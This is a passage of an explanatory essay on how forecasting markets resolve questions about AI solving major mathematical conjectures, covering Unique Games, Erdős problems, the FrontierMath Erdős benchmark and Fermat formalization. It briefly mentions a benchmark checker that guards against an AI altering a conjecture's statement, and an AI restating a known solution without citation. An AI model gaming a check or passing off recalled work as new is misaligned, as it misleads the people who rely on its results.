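Some of the results had been checked more thoroughly than others. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, reports that OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version "could have issues". The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of sign errors and repaired fourteen others. Such errors aren't a concern for the Unique Games proof because it has a Lean version.

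### A clearer case for YES

The Unique Games result is a proof, so the question about disproofs doesn't arise. It also satisfies the rule on versions, because it proves more than Khot's conjecture requires. It shows that the puzzles are hard even when every condition requires one value to equal the other plus a fixed amount.

The evidence on the 90% rule is better here than for the Jacobian conjecture. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. This result may not be one of them, but there is no report of a human contribution to the argument.

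A human result from the same weeks is a reason to examine the three-month rule more closely. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, received messages on September 11 about a rumored OpenAI proof. Minzer and two doctoral students had proved a related but weaker statement, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture, and were still writing it up. According to Huxiu, they posted a 95-page preprint on September 14 with a note that the mathematics was complete but the presentation wasn't yet what they wanted.

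This preprint was 22 days old when OpenAI released its proof, and OpenAI's manuscript is dated September 23. If the proof depended on Minzer's work, van Doorn could call it a collaboration. That is unlikely, because a rumor of OpenAI's proof prompted the team to publish. The human results that *What the Machine Invented* lists as part of the formalization are also years old, and van Doorn's rule explicitly allows an AI to cite older work.

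The remaining condition is acceptance by most mathematicians. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that people were "pretty sure" of the proof but that hardly anyone had understood any of the new results. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked toward a proof for years, found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". But van Doorn's rules don't require a readable paper, and they let people rewrite the proof without making it count as a collaboration. Unlike the Clay institute's rules, they also don't require mathematicians to understand a proof before accepting it, so specialists can rely on the Lean check.

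The market has no recorded resolution. Its latest stored price, 21%, is from about five weeks before Alpöge's post, and there is no record of what van Doorn or the traders said afterward. If van Doorn follows the written rules, the Unique Games proof should be enough to resolve "before 2027" and every later year as YES, even if the Jacobian counterexample fails the 90% rule. The Riemann proof is a weaker candidate because Alpöge himself contributed to it.

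## Questions that require publication in a journal

Van Doorn's market can pay out on a proof that no journal has published. An older Manifold market by Matthew Barnett, *Will an AI solve any important mathematical conjecture before January 1st, 2030?*, requires a journal to publish the solution in an article that credits an AI and explains its contribution. A Metaculus question asks when the *Annals of Mathematics*, often considered the top journal in the field, will name a computer program as an author.

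### The lists and the journals

Barnett's market was at 80% in January 2025, 76% in April, and 71% in July, the date of the latest available copy. Only two more traders joined in those six months and total trading stayed at about 21,000 mana, so the nine-point fall probably reflects a few small trades.

A conjecture is "important" under the rules if it appears on the Clay Mathematics Institute's list, in Richard Guy's book *Unsolved Problems in Number Theory*, or on the Open Problem Garden, a website that collects unsolved problems. This definition is generous. The Garden rates each problem's importance in stars, and in July 2026, 22 of the 39 problems on its *Basic Graph Theory* page had only two. The site still accepts posts, and most of its recent activity that month was video game tips. Unlike van Doorn, Barnett didn't fix a date for the lists, so problems added later could count.

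Barnett's question, which he had GPT-4 write, originally required publication in the *Annals* or one of two other leading journals. One trader asked why several journals of about the same rank were excluded, and another wondered how likely those three were to publish a solution to one of the listed problems. Barnett then changed the rule to allow any journal that has rigorous peer review, is listed in MathSciNet, Web of Science or Scopus, and has an impact factor of at least 1.0.

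An impact factor is roughly the average number of citations that each of a journal's recent articles receives per year. The three tests seem meant to exclude journals that publish almost anything, but mathematics papers gather citations slowly, so the last test may also exclude some respectable journals. Barnett accepts a figure from either of two sources. One of them, the Scimago Journal Rank, weights citations by where they come from, so a journal near the threshold could pass on one measure and fail on the other.

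A proof counts only if the journal's reviewers consider it valid and nobody retracts it or shows it to be wrong within six months of publication. The six-month wait should catch errors that readers notice quickly, though the Clay Institute waits two years. The rules don't specify what happens to a paper published in October 2029, whose six months would end after the market's deadline.

### An insight in 5,000 words

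Under the most unusual rule, the AI must have "autonomously discovered" the main breakthrough, and a summary of that breakthrough must fit into 5,000 words and 2,000 mathematical symbols. The summary must be good enough that a mathematician in the same area who read it a few years earlier would probably have solved the whole conjecture within a year. The hypothetical mathematician can't use AI more advanced than what existed in 2015, presumably so that a modern system can't fill in the hard parts.

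The comments suggest that this requirement was meant to exclude brute-force computer searches. The user BoltonBailey thought YES was likely because somebody would pick a listed problem and run an AI-assisted search for counterexamples. Another user doubted that such a search should count, since mathematicians had long used computers in similar ways. A third mentioned Marijn Heule, one of the researchers behind the Pythagorean triples proof, and said his SAT solvers had produced "utterly massive brute force proofs" without any insight.

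A further comment pointed out that the rule excludes long computations but still accepts short results that a computer found by searching, whether or not anyone would call them insightful. The example was the counterexample to the Aouchiche–Hansen conjecture, which bounds a certain quantity for every graph (a set of points joined by lines). A path with enough clusters of four mutually connected points attached to it breaks the bound, so the counterexample can be explained in a sentence.

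The published article must also credit the AI explicitly, which rules out cases where people only suspect that an AI did the work. It should explain why the AI's discovery was necessary, how it differed from earlier approaches and how it shaped the rest of the proof. It should also give evidence that humans had found the problem hard. Mathematicians have little reason to write all this in a paper. It is also nearly impossible to show that the discovery was necessary, because somebody may later find a proof without it.

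By January 2025 one trader had put the chance that an AI would completely solve an important conjecture by itself at over 90%, but thought the conditions on how the article describes it might lower the chance of the question resolving yes to about 40%. The market price was between the two figures, so traders on the whole either expected Barnett to be lenient about the article or were less confident that an AI would solve such a conjecture.

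### A short counterexample and a very long proof

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture passes the insight test because it consists of only three polynomials, and any specialist who received them in 2020 could have refuted the conjecture the same day. The conjecture has to be in the Open Problem Garden to count, since it isn't on Clay's list and Guy's book is about number theory. Alpöge would also need to show that Claude found the counterexample without being told where to look. Attribution should be easy, since *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) already cites the result as the work of "Alpöge and Claude Fable 5".

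In the week of that counterexample, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune that AI couldn't yet create a delicate 150-page proof with hundreds of steps, and that language models tended to bridge gaps with plausible-sounding filler. Four months later, Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean, which checks every step and so doesn't accept filler.

The Riemann hypothesis is on Clay's list, and the length of the proof doesn't matter in itself, because Barnett limits only the length of the summary of the main insight. The autonomy clause is also easier for this proof to satisfy than van Doorn's 90% rule, because it covers only the main breakthrough. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea, the chain of theta lifts.

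But a mathematician might not have been able to finish the proof within a year from a summary of that idea. Alpöge's note is such a summary, and if specialists who know the proof is correct can't follow it, specialists in 2022 would hardly have completed the proof from it. Someone may write a better 5,000-word summary, but Barnett can't test it on specialists from 2022 and would have to rely on experts' guesses. The rule could therefore accept a polynomial map that some mathematicians consider a minor discovery and reject a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

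### Covering every edge twice

A July 2026 result on the cycle double cover conjecture fits Barnett's rules better than either of these. In the 1970s several mathematicians conjectured that any graph without a "bridge" (a line whose removal would disconnect part of the graph) has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. For the edges of a cube, the loops around the six faces work, because each edge borders two faces. Open Problem Garden lists the conjecture as one of only two problems in basic graph theory with four stars.

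OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* is three pages long. An earlier argument reduces the problem to graphs in which three lines meet at every point. A theorem from the 1970s then guarantees that each line can be labeled with three binary digits, not all 0, so that the three labels at every point add up to 000. Each digit is added separately without carrying, so the labels at one point could be 001, 010 and 011.

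The key step replaces each label with a pair of strings that sum to it. For the three labels above, the pairs could be {000, 001}, {001, 011} and {000, 011}, in which each string appears exactly twice. Suppose this is true at every point. Then the lines whose pairs contain 000 form separate loops, because exactly two of them meet at each point they reach. The same holds for each of the other seven strings. Every line has two strings in its pair, so it lies on exactly two loops.

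However, the points at the two ends of a line may require different pairs. We can shift all the strings at a point by adding the same string to each. The rest of the proof uses linear algebra to show that some choice of shifts makes the two ends of every line agree. This requires a certain count to be even, and it is, because each relevant line is counted once at each end.

The insight clearly fits within Barnett's limits, and a graph theorist of the 1980s who received it could have finished the proof quickly. The evidence on autonomy is also unusually good. OpenAI states in its paper that the proof is "entirely due to" GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and it released the prompt as *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland described most of that prompt as scaffolding to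 make the model put in enough effort. Its instructions were to use up to 64 agents and not to think of giving up for at least eight hours. The model took just under one hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*.

The proof is weakest on novelty. Scientific American found that it had surprisingly few new ideas and mostly combined methods people had already tried. Sutherland suspects that some problems have easy solutions but experts avoid them because they are reputed to be hard. In his rules, Barnett asks for evidence that humans had struggled with the problem. Decades of partial results should provide that evidence, but the article has to describe them. Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticized its lack of citations, so a journal version would probably need a fuller account of earlier work.

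Barnett also requires the proof to be published in a refereed journal. It had not appeared in a refereed publication as of July 2026, as Weisstein notes in *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, though it did have a Lean version. There is some reason for this requirement. Alexander Souza claimed a proof in a 2012 preprint, according to a reader's comment on Open Problem Garden's *Cycle double cover conjecture* page, and the problem was still on the site's list fourteen years later.

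### AI proofs that journals have accepted

Journals accept proofs by AI if people write the articles. In May 2026 the startup Axiom Math said five leading journals had accepted papers with proofs by its system AxiomProver, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Researchers give the system a problem in ordinary language, and it translates the problem into Lean and looks for a proof. A separate checker verifies each step, and mathematicians then write an explanation.

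Axios didn't name the journals, and there is no sign that any of the five papers solves a problem on Barnett's lists. Axiom Math's *Primes* presents a theorem about "partially regular" prime numbers. Another of the company's theorems settled "Fel's conjecture". In the chat thread *AxiomProver solves an open problem* (Nguyễn, Roberts and Browning, 2026), Thomas Browning called the announcement "slightly overhyped" and admitted not knowing who Fel was. Barnett's lists are meant to exclude conjectures like Fel's, which have a name but little history.

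No AI solution is yet known to have passed all of Barnett's tests, but there are many candidates. Jin and colleagues examined 32,944 mathematics preprints from March 1 to August 20, 2026. In papers that disclosed a substantive mathematical contribution by AI, they counted 717 entries for named open problems. According to the preprints, 510 of these were fully resolved, 329 by proof and 181 by disproof. An AI model sorted the papers, and neither it nor the researchers checked the mathematics. Some of the problems are surely obscure, and some of the solutions may be wrong.

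Even so, only one of them has to pass, and authors have until the end of 2029. The probability of YES looks considerably higher than the 71% of July 2025 if Barnett treats the detailed requirements for the article as guidance. If he insists that the authors argue in print for the AI's necessity, novelty and impact, the trader's 40% is easier to defend.

### A computer program in the *Annals*

Barnett requires an article to credit an AI, which could be done in a declaration or an acknowledgment. Question 4880, Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, requires the program to be named in the byline. In January 2025 the median forecast of its 29 forecasters was May 2030. They also gave a 25% chance that it would happen before July 22, 2025, and a 9.3% chance that it would happen after 2099. The 25% was far too high for a period of six months, and may have come from old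 forecasts that nobody had updated.

By August 2025, the median had moved to November 2029, according to a list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* (2022). A June 2026 copy of the same page gives December 2028, with 32 forecasters. The forecasters were presumably responding to AI's progress in mathematics, but the main obstacle is the journal's policy.

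In late November 2026, the *Submission Guidelines* of Annals of Mathematics included the rule "AI agents cannot be named authors." The human authors must take full responsibility for the paper, including its citations. If an AI contributed an idea or a proof, they must describe the contribution and state where it appears in the paper. A paper that follows this policy can't settle the Metaculus question, but it would supply much of the attribution that Barnett asks for.

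Other publishers have similar rules. The London Mathematical Society bars generative AI tools from authorship in its journals and requires authors to declare any use of AI in generating ideas or constructing proofs. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* also tells authors not to list AI tools on the byline. Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, as Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains. The committee rules out AI tools as authors, however good they are at mathematics, because they can't take responsibility for a paper, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright.

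By May 2026 an AI had produced work of the required quality. OpenAI's model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of a given size in the plane. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted the paper for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* made the same comparison, and according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a journal at that level. If the question were only about ability, its answer would arguably be 2026.

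The paper's only listed author was OpenAI. A company isn't a computer program, so that byline wouldn't settle the question even if the *Annals* accepted it. Computational Complexity compares it to the "ATLAS Collaboration", the name under which nearly three thousand physicists published their work on the Higgs boson, and suggests that OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes in a journal. The three-page graph paper also needs a person to agree to be its author before it can appear in a journal with a policy like that of the *Annals* and so help to settle Barnett's market.

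There is an argument for changing this convention. Gowers thinks that no human should get credit for the unit distance solution, so a journal that accepts only human authors would have nobody suitable to name. David Holmes, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several roles, such as having the idea, writing the text, answering questions about it and being embarrassed by mistakes. An AI can fill some of these roles but not all. But the declaration has wide support among mathematicians, so a quick change is unlikely. For the median of December 2028 to be right, the *Annals* would have to reverse its policy within about two years. A much later date seems more likely, and the journal may never change its policy.

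The creator of Manifold's *Benchmark Gap #4* tried to avoid this difficulty. In this market, nine traders expected 37 months to pass between an AI mastering three standard tests and an AI becoming first or joint first author of a published mathematics paper. The creator will also accept a paper that credits an AI with significant contributions to both the proof and the choice of what to prove, because the aim is to detect an AI that "does the work of a mathematician". Journals would allow such a credit today. The graph-covering proof would still not qualify, because OpenAI's staff chose the problem.

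## Erdős problems and solutions already in the literature

Journal referees have a good chance of noticing that an AI's "new" theorem is already in print, but forecasters who rely on a company's announcement don't have that protection. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found the solutions in existing papers. Over the following year, people tried AI on hundreds more of these problems. There were more literature rediscoveries, in which an AI "solves" a problem whose solution is already in print, and some were much harder to recognize.

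### The ten problems of October 2025

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Thomas Bloom's Erdős Problems website one evening that month. According to Scientific American, he came upon problem 339 and thought it looked too straightforward to still be open. GPT-5 found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke kept searching, and their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) lists earlier solutions to ten problems and notable partial progress on ten others.

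The executive presented the ten solutions as GPT-5's own. Bloom replied on X that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he hadn't known about. He thought its literature searches were impressive enough without the exaggeration.

The word "open" caused much of the confusion. On Bloom's site it means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, not that experts have looked for one and failed. Bloom warns on his page *Erdős Problem #486* that "there may be literature on this problem that I am unaware of". Erdős published more than 1,500 papers and scattered his questions across many sources, so some had never had a proper literature search. At the end of October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems were open in this sense. If a forecasting question had relied on this label alone, its creator could have counted all ten October results.

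Even before GPT-5, some Erdős problems changed status because people found solutions already in the literature. These were among the 111 status changes that Quanta Magazine reports before September 2025. AI made the searching much faster. By early 2026, it had helped move about 100 problems to "solved", mostly through literature searches, according to Scientific American.

### What an AI can do with an "open" problem

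When an AI finds a published solution, as GPT-5 did for problem 339, it is easy to see that the solution isn't new because the model cites the paper. An AI can also restate a known solution without citing anything. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. One of them, problem 397, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. GPT-5.2 Pro may have reproduced a solution from its training data or worked one out, and readers can't easily tell which from the proof.

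In other cases the AI adapts a method that worked on a similar problem. Tao wrote that an AI had solved problem 728 "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. Nobody knew of the same result in print, but people found similar results with similar proofs. For problem 1196, an AI found a proof using an approach that no one had taken.

*From Solvers to Research*, a July 2026 survey, includes roughly 125 entries with little human involvement. No one had identified comparable literature for about 60 of them. For about 25 others, people found comparable literature afterward, and nearly 40 built on literature known from the start. About half of these results thus looked new, but people may still find comparable literature for some of them.

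Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia worked through 700 Erdős problems. According to the survey, the company classified 13 as addressed, five with seemingly new solutions and eight with solutions already in the literature. Most of the 13 were successful literature searches, so 13 out of 700 isn't a success rate for proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* credits Aletheia with four autonomous solutions instead of five.

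### Problem 281 and a forgotten theorem

Erdős and Ronald Graham posed problem 281 in 1980. It concerns an infinite list of whole numbers, with a remainder chosen for each. An integer is "covered" if dividing it by some number on the list leaves the remainder chosen for that number. The problem assumes that the covered integers make up 100% of all integers, whatever remainders are chosen. Erdős and Graham asked whether, for any share below 100%, such as 99%, some finite part of the list must cover at least that share for every choice of remainders.

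In January 2026 Neel Somani obtained from an AI model a proof for an Erdős problem that used ergodic theory, the study of the long-run averages of changing systems. Tao was especially impressed that the model had avoided errors in the order of limits, which he thought earlier models would almost certainly have made. He added the proof to his public record of AI work on Erdős problems, describing it as perhaps the clearest case so far of an AI solution with no precedent in the literature.

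Soon afterward a user called KoishiChan found a much shorter solution using a theorem by Rogers. The theorem implies that, for any finite list, the covered share is smallest when every remainder is zero. For example, with the numbers 2 and 4, choosing remainder 0 for both covers only the even numbers, which are half of all integers. Choosing remainder 0 for 2 and remainder 1 for 4 covers three quarters. So only the case where all remainders are zero needs checking, and Harold Davenport and Erdős had settled that case in 1936.

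Rogers's theorem appears in print only on three pages of a 1966 book, and Tao could find just a few later papers that cited it. Erdős seems to have forgotten it or never known of it. Tao then moved the AI proof out of the section for results without precedent.

The AI's argument differed from this older route, and there is no sign that anyone had combined the two theorems before. But the answer had followed from published work for decades. Similarly, according to Scientific American, Google's Gemini found a remark in a 1981 paper that had solved Problem 1089 without the paper's authors realizing it.

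### Problem 1196 and a new connection

Problem 1196 concerns "primitive" sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. Erdős measured the size of such a set by adding up 1/(a log a) for every number a in it. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that this sum is at most slightly more than 1 if all the numbers are very large. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University, who had been thinking about the problem for seven years, had proved the best known upper bound, about 1.399.

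In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur in southwest England, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. A commenter copied his prompt into the discussion of pr337h4m's post *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*. The prompt told the model not to search the internet and asked for a "non-trivial, novel and creative" proof. The model ran for about 80 minutes. The ban on searching kept it from looking up a solution, but it could still have recalled one from its training data.

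Alexeev, Barreto and six colleagues, including Price, Lichtman and Tao, developed the idea into a general method in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). The method starts with a whole number n and repeatedly divides it by a random factor. The factor must be a power of a prime p, and the chance of picking it is log p / log n. For 12, the chance is 28% for 2, 28% for 4 and 44% for 3. These chances always add up to 100%.

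Each number in the chain divides the one before it, so a chain can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities that a random chain contains each member therefore add up to at most 1. One can choose the random chains so that each large number a appears with a probability of almost 1/(a log a) or more, so the sum in the conjecture can't be much larger than 1.

Random processes of this kind are called Markov chains. Tao wrote that the AI's paper "inadvertently highlighted a tighter connection" between Markov chains and the study of how whole numbers factor, although older work contains hints of it. He considered this a meaningful contribution beyond the problem itself. Alexeev and colleagues also used the method to prove another conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which mathematicians had seen as a unifying statement for the area. They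 believe researchers had overlooked the method since a 1935 paper by Erdős.

Nature reported that the strategy surprised specialists, and Lichtman compared it to a chess opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention". These reactions are much stronger evidence of novelty than an "open" label on a website. Lichtman had consulted several other experts on the problem over the years, and they would probably have known of a published solution.

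### The five cases under forecasting rules

Questions about Erdős problems seem to be rare or absent on Metaculus and Manifold. The best substitute is to apply the rules of broader questions to Erdős problems. Van Doorn's market on 129 conjectures excludes problems that a human solved beforehand. None of the five problems below is a test of his actual list, but his rule would separate them as follows.

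| Problem | What the AI did | Would the rule exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| 339 | Found a published solution | Yes |
| 397 | Proved a known test question | Yes |
| 281 | Gave a new proof of something two old theorems imply | Unclear |
| 728 | Adapted known methods | No |
| 1196 | Introduced a new method | No |

For problem 281, the literal reading favors the AI, because no human is known to have solved it first. A creator who followed Tao's classification could still reasonably exclude it. A creator who paid out on the day of the announcement would have done so before anyone mentioned Rogers, so van Doorn's plan to leave time for disputes is useful even when a proof is clearly correct.

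Barnett's market is more exposed to this problem because one of its three source lists is Guy's book on number theory, which contains many of Erdős's questions. Barnett requires the AI to have discovered the main breakthrough itself, so finding the solution in an existing paper would not count, but unknowingly reinventing an old proof might. The market also requires a refereed article, which would probably rule out most such cases.

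### FrontierMath Erdős

Epoch AI tried to remove much of this ambiguity by choosing the problems before testing any model. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 1, 2026) introduced 68 conjectures that Bloom had picked from the 652 problems then open on his site. Bloom had earlier criticized people for using the whole site to measure AI, because the problems vary so much. Many of those AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques.

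For the new set, Bloom chose problems whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a lot of attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is less likely. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber by August 2026.

Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* describes a test in which each AI gets one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The AI must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, and an independent program checks that the proof is valid and that the AI hasn't changed the statement. Fifty of the 68 Lean statements came from the Formal Conjectures collection. Epoch AI had an AI write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

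The models have no internet access, but they can consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. The library's cutoff doesn't by itself prevent copying, because the models trained on much newer material. The better safeguard is that nobody knew of a solution to any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, and Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists June 2026 as the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested.

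Someone could still find an earlier solution. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a similar project, dropped a problem from its benchmark because the answer was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom also warn that a solution to an open problem may contain no significant new idea. Their test can show that a model didn't copy a known answer, but experts still have to judge how much of the argument is new.

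Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It proved problem 126 and disproved problem 74, for a score of 3%. Two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable scored zero. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but use up its budget while formalizing it. For example, OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose, but a later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI.

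GPT-6 Astra also disproved problem 1 during the official run, but Epoch AI didn't count it. The problem dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that it can be smaller than any given fraction of 2ⁿ.

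The solution cost $405. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so Epoch AI had measured its spending at an older model's rates and accidentally let it spend more than $300. After correcting for this, Epoch AI had to leave the result out of the score. A question on whether AI would solve the problem should resolve YES on this proof, but the proof wouldn't count toward a question on the benchmark score.

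GPT-6 Astra solved problems 548 and 571 in further attempts with larger budgets, which brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI, many of them in OpenAI's October release. This later count includes anyone's solution at any cost, so the rise from two to 17 doesn't measure progress under fixed conditions.

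### Questions about Epoch AI's other problem set

Forecasters have predicted AI progress on FrontierMath: Open Problems, the older set, which uses custom programs instead of Lean to check answers. The Metaculus question *How many problems solved by AI will the official FrontierMath Open Problems index show* covered Epoch AI's public count on May 1, 2026, and resolved as "1 or fewer". The resolved page shows 118 forecasters and probabilities of 29.3% for exactly two and 8.1% for more than two, which leaves about 63% for the correct answer.

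Metaculus relied on a public count so that it didn't have to judge novelty, but the outcome then depended on Epoch AI's editing of the problem set. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Price and Kevin Barreto with using GPT-5.4 Pro to get the first solution, which was to a problem in the lowest of the set's four levels. In March, Epoch AI had removed another problem, for which it also had an AI-generated solution, because no solution would have been publishable on its own. If that problem had stayed, the count might have reached two. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), AI had solved three problems by July 31.

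The Manifold market on the set's "Breakthrough" problems has a much higher bar. Epoch AI reserves that level for results that a typical mathematician would want to know about even outside their own field. The market price was 49% in early March, 56% on March 24, 51% in an April copy of Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems*, and 53% in June. The number of traders grew from 11 to 46 between early March and April, so the price near 50% had somewhat broader support than before. The creator had also put "hardest math problems" in the title after a trader pointed out that people kept overlooking the restriction to the top level.

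Epoch AI later changed the set of problems that traders were betting on. At the end of July, it removed a top-level problem about knots with unknotting number one because the program that checks solutions might miss correct ones. The market's creator had said that problems added later would count, but not how removed problems would be treated.

The rules on credit changed as well. On August 11 Epoch AI credited humans with finding a polynomial whose symmetry group is M₂₃, because the people involved couldn't separate their own ideas from the AI's. The next day it provisionally credited AI with finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Three humans and Claude had worked on the matrix.

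In September Epoch AI introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that AI was instrumental in solving but didn't solve alone. It suggested counting these as AI solutions when the only choices are human and AI. The market's creator defers to Epoch AI on who gets credit, so YES is now easier to reach than when traders set the June price. The M₂₃ result can't settle the market under either policy, because Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* rates the problem one level too low.

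The market's rule that the AI must come before any human solution "is found" would be hard to apply to a case like problem 281. If someone noticed after the AI's proof that an older theorem already solved the problem, the human solution would have been found later than the AI's, even though it existed earlier. The literal wording favors YES, but the creator might decide that the problem had never really been open.

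No resolution has been recorded, and some of the problems may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that between 10% and 40% of the set has no solution that its programs could check. It left out the Riemann hypothesis, although it is arguably among the hardest problems. A program could have checked a counterexample, but mathematicians didn't expect one to exist.

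## Questions on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem

Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, so traders don't have to worry about whether the theorem can be proved or whether an AI's proof is new. The open question was when a computer would be able to check a proof from beginning to end. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic released a complete Lean proof that Claude had written in eleven days. Manifold has three questions that this proof might settle, but it probably settles only one.

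### Why Fermat was the target

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year closing it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long, according to Anthropic, but it relies on a lot of earlier work. Buzzard (2026) estimates in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* that the whole argument takes two to three thousand pages.

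People who formalize mathematics wanted a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem mainly to test their tools, since hardly anyone doubted the theorem. The computer scientist Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 well-known theorems and tracks which have been formalized. Karatarakis (2024) reported in May that only Fermat's Last Theorem was left.

Kevin Buzzard leads the main human effort. A British research council, the EPSRC, gave him £1 million for five years, and the funding lasts until September 2029, according to Imperial College London's project page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*. In an earlier talk, *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard said he was not claiming that he would finish a complete proof within five years. His grant proposal was only to reduce the theorem to results mathematicians already knew in the 1980s and leave those results for later.

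In April 2026 Buzzard still couldn't see a path to formalizing everything by 2029. AI companies had recently had impressive successes. In March, for example, the company Math Inc. had formalized the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions, which took about a week and 200,000 lines of code. But Buzzard pointed out that these projects used objects already in Mathlib or easy to define. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses objects such as automorphic forms and Shimura varieties, which would take careful planning just to define. When he asked an AI to define a simpler object, Hilbert modular forms, its first answer was wrong and its third was "nearly right".

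In the same talk, Buzzard challenged the AI companies to formalize a theorem of Barry Mazur that every known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relies on. Mazur's proof takes up a 150-page paper from 1977. Buzzard also joked that he could spend the grant on a cruise around the world, come back in 2028 and formalize all of Fermat's Last Theorem in a week with whatever tools were available.

### The three questions

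Grothenfla's question on Manifold is *Will Fermat's last theorem proof be completely formalized in Lean in 2026?* Its rules require the proof to be in Mathlib by December 31, 2026, though its title suggests that any complete Lean proof would count. The price was 11% in March and 9% in May, with only 15 traders.

In January a trader asked whether a proof could exist and convince everyone without being in Mathlib. Buzzard replied that this was "almost certainly what will happen, at least initially". His project's code builds on Mathlib, but he is less strict about quality than Mathlib's maintainers, so moving code into the library takes time. He added that big projects often end with many of their basic facts in Mathlib but not their main theorem. One example was Floris van Doorn's formalization of a theorem by Lennart Carleson.

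The trader concluded that the question measured Mathlib's practices, not whether a formal proof existed. Grothenfla agreed but kept the rules to avoid harming people who had already bet, and considered opening another question. Keeping the rules was fair to the traders, but it makes the price almost useless as a forecast of AI progress. Someone sure Claude would finish the proof in August could still have bought NO at 91%.

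Bolton Bailey's question has a later deadline, the end of 2028, and covers a list of theorems. A complete, verified proof counts if it is in Lean's main library or in a public repository that "has been merged or accepted by the Lean community".

| Stored copy | Traders | Chance for Fermat |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 10 | 34% |
| October 2025 | 15 | 78% |
| April 2026 | 22 | 63% |

The first two prices come from copies of Manifold's *Which theorems will be formally proven in Lean*, and traders more than doubled their estimate between the two copies. By April the title had become *Which theorems will be officially formally proven in Lean*. The addition of "officially" may explain part of the fall from 78% to 63%, since a trader could read it as requiring some kind of official approval, although the rules hadn't changed. Fewer than 1,000 mana had been traded on the whole list by then, so one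 or two people could also have caused the entire fall.

The remaining question, Manifold's *Will we have a formalized proof of the Modularity theorem by 2029-05-01?*, concerns a stronger version of the theorem at the center of Wiles's proof. The question requires only a full formal proof, in Lean or another proof language, that anyone can download. In July 2025 its 28 traders gave this a 65% chance, which is hard to reconcile with the 34% for Fermat on Bailey's list six weeks earlier. The deadlines are only four months apart, and anyone who had formalized the full modularity theorem would have done much of the work for Fermat. The looser rule on publication accounts for some of the gap, but the traders may also have expected Buzzard's grant to cover more than it does. One of them described it as money to "fully formalise" Wiles's proof, until another corrected this by quoting the proposal.

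### The argument Claude formalized

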